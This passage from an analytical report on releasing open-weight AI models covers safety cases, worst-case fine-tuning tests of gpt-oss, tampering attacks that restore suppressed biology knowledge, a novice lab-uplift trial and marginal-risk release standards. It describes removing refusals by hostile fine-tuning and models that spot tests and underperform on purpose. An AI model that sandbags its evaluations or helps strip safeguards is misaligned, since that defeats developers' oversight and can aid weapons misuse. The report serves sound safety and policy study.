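They think data would be a bigger obstacle than computing. The datasets and tests for WMDP cost over $200,000, and an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars to collect good material and have experts check it. But nobody has established how good the material needs to be, and Casper and colleagues are unsure whether obtaining it would be a serious obstacle. If an attacker could assemble it cheaply from public papers, perhaps with another AI model's help, most of the protection would disappear.

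For a larger model, the cost gap between restoring knowledge and training a new model could be much wider. Suppose that Plover, the fictional model with filtered biology, cost $50 million to train, and that a competent team could restore the biology for $100,000. The attack would cost 0.2 per cent as much as training a new model. It would still be too expensive and difficult for nearly all lone attackers, but not for a government or a rich terrorist group.

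If the first team to undo a model's safeguards posted the altered version online, everyone else could download it instead of paying to repeat the work. Thousands of people already share models that have had their refusals removed, but each of those models may have taken only a few minutes to make. Fewer people would spend $100,000 on restoring a model's dangerous knowledge of biology and then give the result away. A developer still can't rule that out, and a single leak would also make the altered model available to others.

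The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names careful selection of training data as one of the two most important techniques for making open releases safer. The other is an audit with full access to the model, including attempts to retrain it for harm. Developers need both, because they don't know how much work an attacker would need to undo the effect of filtering the data until somebody competent has tried.

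## Whether tests can show that a model is too weak to do grave harm

If a model couldn't do grave harm even without its safeguards, its developer has little need to make the safeguards last. To make this inability argument for a model with published weights, the developer has to know what other people could make it do at any time while copies exist.

### From a threat to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that its model is too weak to do grave harm through cyberattacks. The developer starts with the claim that the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk, then breaks it into narrower claims until it reaches something it can measure.

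| Step | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The model helps a technical person with no security expertise to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure | The developer hasn't overlooked an easier route to disaster |
| Proxy task | Puzzles in which the model has to find a flaw in a program, or use one to reach a hidden piece of text | A model that fails the puzzles would also fail at a real attack |
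| Test | The model attempts the puzzles with suitable tools, alone or with some human guidance | The testers drew out the best the model can do |
| Threshold | The score of an apprentice in cybersecurity | Help below this level really is tolerable |
| Conclusion | The model scores lower, so it can't raise a non-expert to the apprentice's level | Everything above holds |

Goemans and colleagues suggest first testing whether a model can help with the threats that require the least skill. A model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. This saves a lot of work, but the tasks that are hard for models often differ from those that are hard for people, so a developer may misjudge which threat is easiest.

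Other steps in the argument can go wrong too. A developer under commercial pressure may choose tasks its model happens to be bad at. The threshold should come from measuring real people, but volunteers may be less determined than attackers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument but doesn't claim it would be sound, even for near-future systems.

Goemans and colleagues admit that nobody can list kinds of cyberattack that don't exist yet. Their template therefore calls for developers to watch for such attacks after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. The last step is impossible once the weights are public, so Goemans and colleagues say that an open release may need more foresight and a more future-proof analysis of the risks.

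The developer also has to decide which attackers to test for. Zhang found that developers often leave this vague and proposes that they specify six things about the attacker before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Fixing these in advance would stop a developer from deciding after a bad result that only weaker attackers mattered. Time is the hardest to limit for an open model, because an attacker can keep a copy for years.

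Ordinary tests reveal very little about what such an attacker could do. The version of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI was about to publish scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI had trained to be more helpful and more skilled in biology scored above the expert baseline. Developers therefore need to test a version deliberately trained for harm when they release a model openly.

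### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the tests the company ran before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The team assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build an equivalent model from scratch. It trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero without much effect on the model's general ability. It also trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology, with access to a web browser, and the other in hacking.

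OpenAI wanted to know whether either version would reach the "High" level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

The biology tests covered the stages of creating a threat, the unwritten know-how of laboratory work, and the ability to find mistakes in experimental procedures. For one test, scientists wrote out procedures that they had used themselves but that weren't available online, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. SecureBio helped run four more tests. The hacking tests were puzzles from security competitions and five simulated computer networks that the model had to attack from start to finish.

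The retrained biology model did about as well as OpenAI's closed model o3 on SecureBio's tests. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. Despite its extensive knowledge, it was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was generally the best of the open models, scoring 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1-0528 on SecureBio's tests, but at least one existing open model came close to it on most of OpenAI's biology tests. The team hadn't retrained those other models for harm, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them.

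Training the model for hacking barely improved its performance. Its score on professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and remained below o3's. Neither model could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. The retrained model mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and giving up too early on promising ideas.

A model that fails a test repeatedly may still be able to pass it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 30 trials for each test on a simulated network. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would fail all 30 about one time in five, yet an attacker who made 20 attempts with it would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. The failures of gpt-oss look too systematic for chance to be a likely explanation, but a developer relying on zero scores should say how high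 a success rate they rule out. For the professional puzzles, OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each to solve three-quarters of them. That would deter someone attacking a live system, where every failure risks detection, but not a well-funded group searching public code for flaws on its own computers.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in biology or hacking even after this training, and the company published the weights. The reasoning was roughly that o3 was below High, and the retrained gpt-oss was no better overall than o3.

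### What the outside reviewers questioned

The weak point in that reasoning is the threshold. METR (2025), one of three outside reviewers of the method, pointed out that o3 was already close to High and had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests. Much therefore depended on the fourth, ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find mistakes in published laboratory procedures. METR asked OpenAI for extra checks, and it emerged that an earlier version of the test had overstated models' performance. OpenAI corrected the test and retested all the models.

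METR also asked what score would count as High. OpenAI replied that it judged the evidence as a whole, and later said that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry. It didn't tell METR what the thresholds were or how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore check the claim that gpt-oss did no better than o3 on most tests much more easily than the claim that o3 was safe enough to serve as the baseline.

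The other two reviewers were SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. The three made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because the test covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI rejected this because it had no other source of the same information.

The review was limited. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out in 14 working days. OpenAI didn't ask METR whether it should publish the weights. It also didn't ask what would happen if, for example, a biology start-up with more resources than the assumed attacker retrained the model extensively for its own purposes and published the result. Attackers could then build on the start-up's work without paying for it.

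OpenAI's team lists further gaps. Its training data was fairly small and contained no examples of unknown flaws in real software. Its supporting software was simple, although other researchers had got better results by dividing work among several AI agents. It also didn't continue the model's original training using the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out, as the attackers in *Deep Ignorance* did with their models.

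The study is still good evidence that a capable attacker using the methods of mid-2025 would not have made gpt-oss much more dangerous than o3. It is weaker evidence about better-funded attackers, and little evidence about methods that nobody had invented yet.

### What prompting misses

Many developers have tested their models much less thoroughly. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that Meta reportedly didn't test tampered versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before publishing them. The paper's experiments show how much developers can miss when they skip such tests.

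They took a Llama model with 8 billion weights and used eight methods to suppress its knowledge of dangerous biology. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with cleverly designed prompts or by changing the model's weights or internal activity. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test used in *Deep Ignorance*, where random guessing would score 25 per cent.

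| Version of the model | No attack | Best prompting attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Knowledge suppressed by circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Knowledge suppressed by "erasure of language memory" | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Knowledge suppressed by Tamirisa and colleagues' method | 28 | 29 | 36 |

The second model still had nearly all its knowledge of the subject, but a tester who used only prompts would have concluded that it had almost none. Tamirisa and colleagues' method resisted much better, but the model it produced could hardly hold a conversation.

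For 64 of 65 models, the better of two forms of hostile fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompting attack, using at most 128 examples and 16 adjustments of the weights. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a prompting attack that most of the team had never seen, and fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60 models. A tampering test therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what people could achieve with prompts, which makes it useful for closed models too.

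All these models came from one small Llama model that had already learned the biology. The experiments show that tampering can expose hidden knowledge, but not how much new ability further training could add, which is the harder question for an open release. Attackers have an interest in such training. Casper and colleagues cite research that found open models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks.

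Testing in 2026 has improved unevenly. *TamperBench* gives researchers a common set of attacks and measures both how harmful a model becomes and how much general ability it keeps, since a model that agrees to everything but can no longer reason is little use to an attacker. It mainly measures how easily safeguards can be removed, so a developer would need other tests to find out whether the model without them could help someone make a weapon. Thinking Machines, by its own account, did no more than remove Inkling's refusals before testing it, and Moonshot's cyber score for Kimi K3.1 Pro is for the model as published. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss gives a fuller account of what a determined attacker could do than any of these.

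### Whether a high score means real help

Even a perfect worst-case test measures performance on a stand-in for the harm. The most direct check in biology so far is a laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet.

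For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were told what to achieve but not how, and had to work out which materials they needed. The researchers who judged the results didn't know who had used a model. The models ran without the filters that normally block answers about dangerous biology, so the filters can't explain the outcome.

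Four people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). Because so few people succeeded, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would fail to detect a true doubling of the success rate more than half the time.

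Other results from the trial suggest that the models did help somewhat. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 69 per cent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. The researchers also pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

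The models did worst on a task that required exact answers about DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because videos show the hand movements.

Leading models had already outscored experts on written biology tests, so the trial shows that a high score doesn't guarantee a large benefit in the laboratory. This is mildly reassuring for inability arguments, because a developer that treated expert-level scores as the danger line in mid-2025 was probably being cautious. But an inability argument also depends on a low score guaranteeing little benefit, and the trial can't show that because all the models in it scored well.

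The trial also cannot show how much models would help a trained biologist, or a group with more than eight weeks. Earlier public laboratory studies were small pilots or covered only short tasks, and there seems to be no published trial of comparable size using models from 2026. Because models have improved considerably, the result is already a poor guide to the best open ones.

In cybersecurity, the gap between test and reality should be smaller, because testers can build a computer network and let the model attack it. The UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack is much closer to the real thing than a multiple-choice question about virology. But simulated networks are simpler than a large company's and often have nobody defending them, so a model may do better in these tests than it would against a careful target.

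### How long a safety margin lasts

A test shows what people could get out of a model at the time. Published weights stay the same, but people find better ways to use them. They write better prompts, connect the model to new tools, build software that lets several copies work together, and train it further with better data.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed such methods in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining* (2023). They found that matching the improvement from most of the methods would have taken more than five times as much computing in the original training. For some, it would have taken more than 20 times as much. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

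Those figures come from models that had received little of this treatment. Developers now include much of it before release. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss to browse the web, run code and reason at length, so its worst-case tests gave mixed results. The biology model improved substantially, but mostly because it stopped refusing and used the browser better. Letting several copies vote on an answer didn't help. In hacking, no additional method the team tried raised scores by more than four percentage points.

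This might mean that most of the easy gains are gone. But OpenAI could try only the methods its staff knew about in 2025, and better software or training might correct faults like bad time management and giving up too soon. Further training can still make a large difference to a recent model. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro largely this way and released it about three months after K3. Moonshot has unusual skill and money, but once weights are public, another company or a government can attempt the same.

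A simple illustration shows how quickly such gains could use up a safety margin. Suppose a model would need 10 times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Effective compute combines the computing used in training with the computing that later improvements are worth. Suppose also that outside improvements are worth a factor of 3 a year. Both numbers are assumptions, not measurements. The margin then lasts

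log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

The result depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Margin at release | Improvements worth 1.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 100 times | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 1,000 times | 17.0 years | 6.3 years | 4.3 years |

If outside improvements continue at a factor of 3 a year, a developer that wanted its model to stay below the threshold for ten years would need a margin of about 59,000 (3^10), which is hardly realistic for a leading model. But the rate may not hold, because there may be a limit to what people can get out of a given set of weights. If outside improvements could never add up to more than a factor of 30, a margin of 30 would be enough permanently. Nobody has established where the limit is, and extensive retraining eventually amounts to building a new model.

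A more basic difficulty is that nobody can yet measure the margin. A developer would have to know what level of ability is dangerous, and Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that even expert-level scores on written tests don't reliably show that a model has reached it. Goemans and colleagues think thresholds for AI risk can't yet be set reliably as numbers, so they describe them in words. Clymer and colleagues propose much easier tests, but these give only a rough idea of the margin. For example, a model that can't break into a small, badly defended network even after hostile training is probably far from being able to break into a bank.

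By the time an old model becomes capable of grave harm, attackers may have moved on to a newer one. The old model would then add little to the danger, but only because of what else people can download, and it would still be capable of grave harm.

### Weak tests and models that hold back

Testers can underestimate a model because they don't try hard enough or don't know the best methods. Goemans and colleagues recommend improving the prompts, tools and training until further effort yields little, and following public rankings to learn what works for others. But some attackers will keep their best methods secret. A government, for example, might have a private collection of software flaws to train on. Goemans and colleagues would allow for this by setting the danger threshold lower than otherwise necessary.

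The same margin has to cover that allowance. Suppose the developer believes its margin is 10, but a better team could already get 4 times as much out of the model. The real margin is then 2.5. If improvements add a factor of 3 each year, that margin would last about ten months instead of 2.1 years.

A lower threshold doesn't help if a model can tell that it is being tested and deliberately does badly. Such a model can fail easy tasks as well as hard ones, so a score far below the threshold is no more reassuring than one just below it. The developer can instead train the model on correct answers, which should make it hard for the model to keep hiding an ability, and then compare the result with the one expected from earlier models in the same family. Goemans and colleagues warn that this training can fail if the examples are poor or don't suit the way the model solves problems.

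In 2024 they thought models were very unlikely to be capable of such deception. The concern is more serious now because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted. It also matters for misuse, because an attacker who trains the model further might release any ability it had hidden from its developer.

Zhang reports that David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Mila institute in Montreal, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". This is too strong for very weak models. The Wikipedia-trained model with 254 million weights in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, for example, clearly couldn't attack a power grid. Krueger's point becomes more convincing as a model's abilities approach the level needed for grave harm, because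 the remaining gap may then be no larger than the tests' possible errors.

Tests may already be unable to show that leading closed models are too weak to do grave harm. In the same month, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately well-resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction, and that ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". Four months later, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the UK AI Security Institute's short hacking tasks. This suggests that developers of the best open models will soon find inability equally hard to prove, though it doesn't show that the two models are equally capable in biology. In its gpt-oss study, OpenAI warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

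## Whether adding little to existing risk is a good enough reason to publish

A developer that can't show its model is too weak to do grave harm can still argue that the marginal risk of publishing it is low, because attackers can already download models just as good. Thinking Machines relied on this argument when it released Inkling in 2026, and OpenAI used it as supporting evidence for gpt-oss. It is probably the easiest argument for an open developer to make, and it gets easier whenever somebody else publishes a dangerous model.

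### Measuring what a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure. They were responding to studies that showed an open model doing something harmful without asking whether people could have done it anyway. Their framework has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
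2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Show how much risk open models add.
5. Work out how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A model that recites facts about a pandemic virus adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia, and an email filter may catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six, including a study of biological weapons and Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. They concluded that none of the six was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong.

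"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" also makes preliminary assessments of two threats using its risk framework. It finds that open models added little risk by helping attackers find software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. But it finds a considerable added risk from fake sexual images, because people were already fine-tuning open image models to depict specific victims, the models could run on a phone, and the available defences were poor. The framework can therefore produce findings unfavourable to open models, even though some of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host them, such as Meta and Hugging Face.

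In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, based its advice to the president on marginal risk in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). According to a summary by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, the NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks instead. The Benton Institute explains that officials would track how long open models take to match the abilities of leading closed ones, develop benchmarks for when to act, and keep enough experts in government to judge the evidence. They could still restrict access later. By January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there was "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness.

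The method has lasted better than the 2024 findings. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to automate the search for software flaws. Their low estimate also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In September 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's open model could build complete attacks on software by itself. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the US government's CAISI had already rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. The 2024 estimate therefore can't justify publishing a model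 in 2026.

### Choosing what to compare a model with

How much risk a release adds depends on the baseline, meaning the models and tools that the developer counts as already available. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, including web search, closed models and hypothetical alternatives, such as offering the same model only as a hosted service. They also warn against assuming that a closed model is safe, because its safeguards may fail.

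Suppose attackers would do 1 unit of harm a year with web search alone, 1.2 units if they also had closed models with good filters, and 4 units if they also had the open models already in circulation. If a new open model would also allow 4 units, its developer could truthfully report that it adds 3 units compared with web search, 2.8 compared with closed models, or nothing compared with existing open models.

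Developers have measured added risk against different baselines. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on a Swiss open model, compares the model's help with chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons to the results of a shallow web search. The comparison includes versions of the model with the refusals removed. With this baseline, the developers could not excuse a dangerous answer by pointing to another open model that would give the same one. They also gave early access to Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against such weapons. Thinking Machines used existing open models as its baseline, which is more permissive.

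### The release of Inkling

Thinking Machines ran three groups of tests on Inkling and Inkling-Small, and reports that the results in all three were similar to those of other open models. The first group measured what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second tested how they responded to harmful requests, including while acting as agents with tools. The third used text, images and audio in 17 languages, and paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones to check whether the models could tell them apart.

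Of the four outside testers, FAR.AI and Apollo Research concentrated on dangerous abilities and scheming, and Apollo also looked for signs that Inkling knew it was being tested. Scale AI looked for ways to make it break Thinking Machines' rules of behaviour, and Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide or eating disorders. According to Thinking Machines, the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond that of existing open models, or, for those that examined safeguards, found Inkling's no weaker than those of other open models. The safeguards finding offers little reassurance, because people can remove other open models' refusals in minutes.

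The versions that Thinking Machines had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests gave no new help with weapons or hacking either. The company pointed out that defenders already had to deal with models at least as strong, and concluded that publication was "not likely to add material risk" beyond that of existing open models.

This is decent evidence that Inkling gave attackers few new abilities in mid-2026, though the tests did not include versions trained to be better at biology or hacking. It doesn't show that Inkling is safe, because if the open models it matched can help someone cause a disaster, Inkling may be able to as well.

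Comparing test scores also doesn't establish how easily people could use the model for harm. Thinking Machines accepts that it isn't enough for a model to stay within the abilities of existing ones, and says it considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its ease of customisation or its accessibility would make misuse easier. Its published answer is mainly that people can already download models of comparable or greater strength. But a model that matched Kimi K3 and ran on one server, instead of 64 specialised chips, would give many more people access to the same abilities.

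The company also doesn't define "material." It gives no figure for how much added risk would have stopped the release, so a rival or regulator can't apply the same standard to the next model.

### How small additions become large ones

Even a precise limit on added risk would not answer the main objection to the standard, which is that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each release looks acceptable by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises this objection, and Tse and colleagues repeat it in their framework.

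Suppose each developer may publish a model up to 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one already available. If the riskiest model starts at 1, the next can reach 1.1, and the one after that can reach 1.21 because it is compared with 1.1. After twelve releases the risk can reach about 3.1 times the original level (1.1^12), although each developer could truthfully say it had added only a tenth.

| Increase allowed at each release | After 6 releases | After 12 releases | After 24 releases |
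|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times | 3.1 times | 9.8 times |
| 20% | 3.0 times | 8.9 times | 79 times |

When the developers of a model called Beam assessed its biological risk in November 2026, they compared it with twelve open models, including GLM-5.3, Inkling and gpt-oss-120b, which was 15 months old (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). They rated Beam's effect on biological, chemical, cyber and loss-of-control risks as "Limited". Thinking Machines had justified Inkling by comparing it with earlier models, and Inkling was now part of the comparison for a later one.

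The table shows how much the rule would allow risk to rise, not how much it has risen. Many new models are weaker than the best available and leave the maximum unchanged. If only six of twelve releases added the full 10 per cent and the rest added nothing, the risk would reach 1.8 times its starting level rather than 3.1 times. But current tests can't reliably detect a 10 per cent difference in risk, so a developer might exceed the limit without knowing it.

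Risk can also accumulate when no new model is better overall than the old ones. Suppose an attack has two steps. Model A gives an attacker a 90 per cent chance of completing the first step and a 20 per cent chance of completing the second, and with model B those chances are swapped. With either model alone, the attacker succeeds 18 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.2). With both, the attacker uses A for the first step and B for the second, and succeeds 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). A developer that compared only the models' overall scores would conclude that B added nothing to A.

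Better defences can offset the added risk. If defenders cut the risk by a tenth between releases, and each release added the full 10 per cent allowed, the total after twelve releases would be about 89 per cent of the original (0.99^12). That may be possible for hacking, where the strongest models also help defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Defences against pandemics improve much more slowly.

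### How one release changes the standard for the next

Z.ai's GLM models show how quickly the level of existing risk can change. The safety nonprofit SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Any developer that released a model after June could therefore count a capable model that refused none of these tasks as part of the existing risk.

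The baseline that GLM-5.2 set is higher on some tests than on others. The security company Irregular found the model about as capable at cyber tasks as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but less reliable. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it failed every challenge in a set of long, multi-step attacks, often after a promising start. A new model might match GLM-5.2 on short tasks and still be the first open model able to finish a long attack. In that case, a developer that tested only short tasks would wrongly report no added risk.

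Two months later, Z.ai raised the baseline again with GLM-5.3. The model's staged release in August delayed the weights by only two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then published them under a licence that allows almost any use. By November, Beam's developers were using GLM-5.3 as a comparison.

Z.ai could not have argued, as Thinking Machines did for Inkling, that its model added little to existing risk, because no other open model was as good at hacking. The standard is least useful for the first developer to give the public a dangerous ability. Comparing its model with existing ones can show that publishing would add a lot of risk, but not how much is too much. Once it publishes, every other developer can release a similar model and claim to add almost nothing, so the least cautious developer in effect decides for the rest,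 as with the unilateralist's curse.

Some developers' safety rules make this more likely. In its April 2025 safety policy, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the level of risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. Companies that accept the European Union's voluntary safety commitments can likewise drop the required theft protections for a model if a more capable one is available for download. This is sensible for a single company, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, but it also means that one company's release can loosen the rules for many others.

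The framework by Tse and colleagues allows a similar drift in how closely developers examine their models. Open models that exceed the best closed ones need the most intensive testing and an outside audit. Those at the same level need standardised tests, and those well below it need only simplified ones. If OpenAI or Anthropic releases a stronger closed model, an open model could move into a less demanding category without becoming less dangerous. Better filters on the closed model would not protect anyone from the open one. Tse and colleagues limit this risk by setting red lines that no release may cross, and by asking developers to review periodically whether the trend across many releases calls for a different threshold.

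### Why the standard still has defenders

Withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already public. If Thinking Machines had kept Inkling private, an attacker could have downloaded another model, while companies and researchers would have lost whatever Inkling did better. A safety rule that burdens honest users without hindering attackers is hard to justify.

This reply is sound when the models are equivalent, including in price, ease of use and the tasks each does best. But it doesn't excuse the developer that published first, and it doesn't address the risk that builds up when each model is slightly more dangerous than the last.

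Developers could keep small increases in risk from adding up by fixing the baseline at a date. If each new model could be at most 10 per cent riskier than what was available on 1 January 2026, the limit would stay the same however many releases followed. Developers could instead exclude other open models from the comparison, as the Apertus team did when it compared its model with web search. In either case, a rival's reckless release would not change what others were allowed to publish.

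A fixed baseline has the disadvantage of forbidding releases that would add almost no risk. Suppose a university builds a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 but much better at translating African languages. The university would have to withhold it because of a danger that would exist anyway. A rule that nobody can justify in cases like this may not last long, especially if companies in other countries ignore it. The baseline would also need occasional revision as defences improve, and developers would lobby to raise it.

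### An absolute limit or a balance of costs and benefits

An absolute limit needs no baseline. The developer asks whether its model could cause more than a set amount of harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, regardless of what other models can do. This works even for the first developer to reach a dangerous ability, and later releases can't change the limit. The red lines in Tse and colleagues' framework are limits of this kind. But a developer needs to know how its test scores relate to deaths or damage, and nobody can yet measure that reliably. Like a fixed baseline, an absolute limit also forbids a harmless duplicate of a model that is already public.

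Neither an absolute limit on risk nor a test of marginal risk includes benefits. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework is not a complete guide to release, partly because it has no way to weigh added benefits against added risks or to account for what is lost by withholding a model. They also left AI takeover out of their analysis because they considered it too speculative.

Soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt focused on both considerations in an Effective Altruism Forum essay, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* He guessed that open models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than if only well-guarded closed models had that ability. In most years these models would kill nobody, but they would add a small chance of a pandemic.

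Greenblatt starts from Covid-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, and thinks such models would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. An increase of exactly 0.1% would mean an average of 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 deaths a year would require an increase of about 0.33%, or some pandemics much deadlier than Covid-19. He stresses that the estimate is very uncertain and depends heavily on how many fairly competent bioterrorists there are.

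He values the annual loss at between $100 billion and $1 trillion and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are worth that much. Yet he thinks publication would probably do more good than harm, because he expects open models to reduce the risk of AI taking over. They let researchers outside AI companies study and retrain capable models, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and the expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity.

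That last figure is large enough to determine the result. Twenty per cent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, or 16,000 times the annual deaths Greenblatt expects from open models. If a year of open availability reduced those 1.6 billion expected deaths by more than one part in 16,000, it would prevent more deaths than it caused. If it increased them by the same fraction, open models would do harm in both ways. Greenblatt notes that open models might increase the danger by helping outsiders make AI more powerful. Nobody can measure an effect that small or be confident of its direction, so his conclusion depends almost entirely on judgement.

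Greenblatt seems to recognise this in his practical advice. He would not campaign for publishing such models, because it means accepting many deaths for an uncertain benefit. He also thinks people mainly worried about takeover shouldn't campaign against publication at this level of ability, partly because the fight would be politically damaging. He would still press companies to keep their safety promises, test their models properly, filter out virology data and support stricter screening of DNA orders. He says it would be "unilateral and aggressive" for a company to publish such a model on its own authority. He would object less if an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, made the decision.

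His view would change for more capable models. He expects open release to become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half or can copy themselves and survive without human help, and probably also once they can greatly accelerate research into new biological weapons. The benefits of open release would also shrink if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do this since he wrote, though only for a few organisations.

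The standards lead to different decisions:

| Standard | First developer to reach a dangerous ability | Developer whose model only matches public ones | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk, with a baseline that moves | Finds a large added risk, but has no limit to apply | Publishes | Small additions accumulate |
| Marginal risk, with a fixed baseline | Withholds if the addition exceeds the allowance | Withholds, though this prevents little | People have to agree on the baseline and defend it |
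| Absolute limit on harm | Withholds | Withholds, though this prevents little | Tests can't yet measure harm reliably |
| Net benefit | Publishes if the expected benefits are greater | Publishes if the model has any real advantage for honest users | The largest costs and benefits are guesses |

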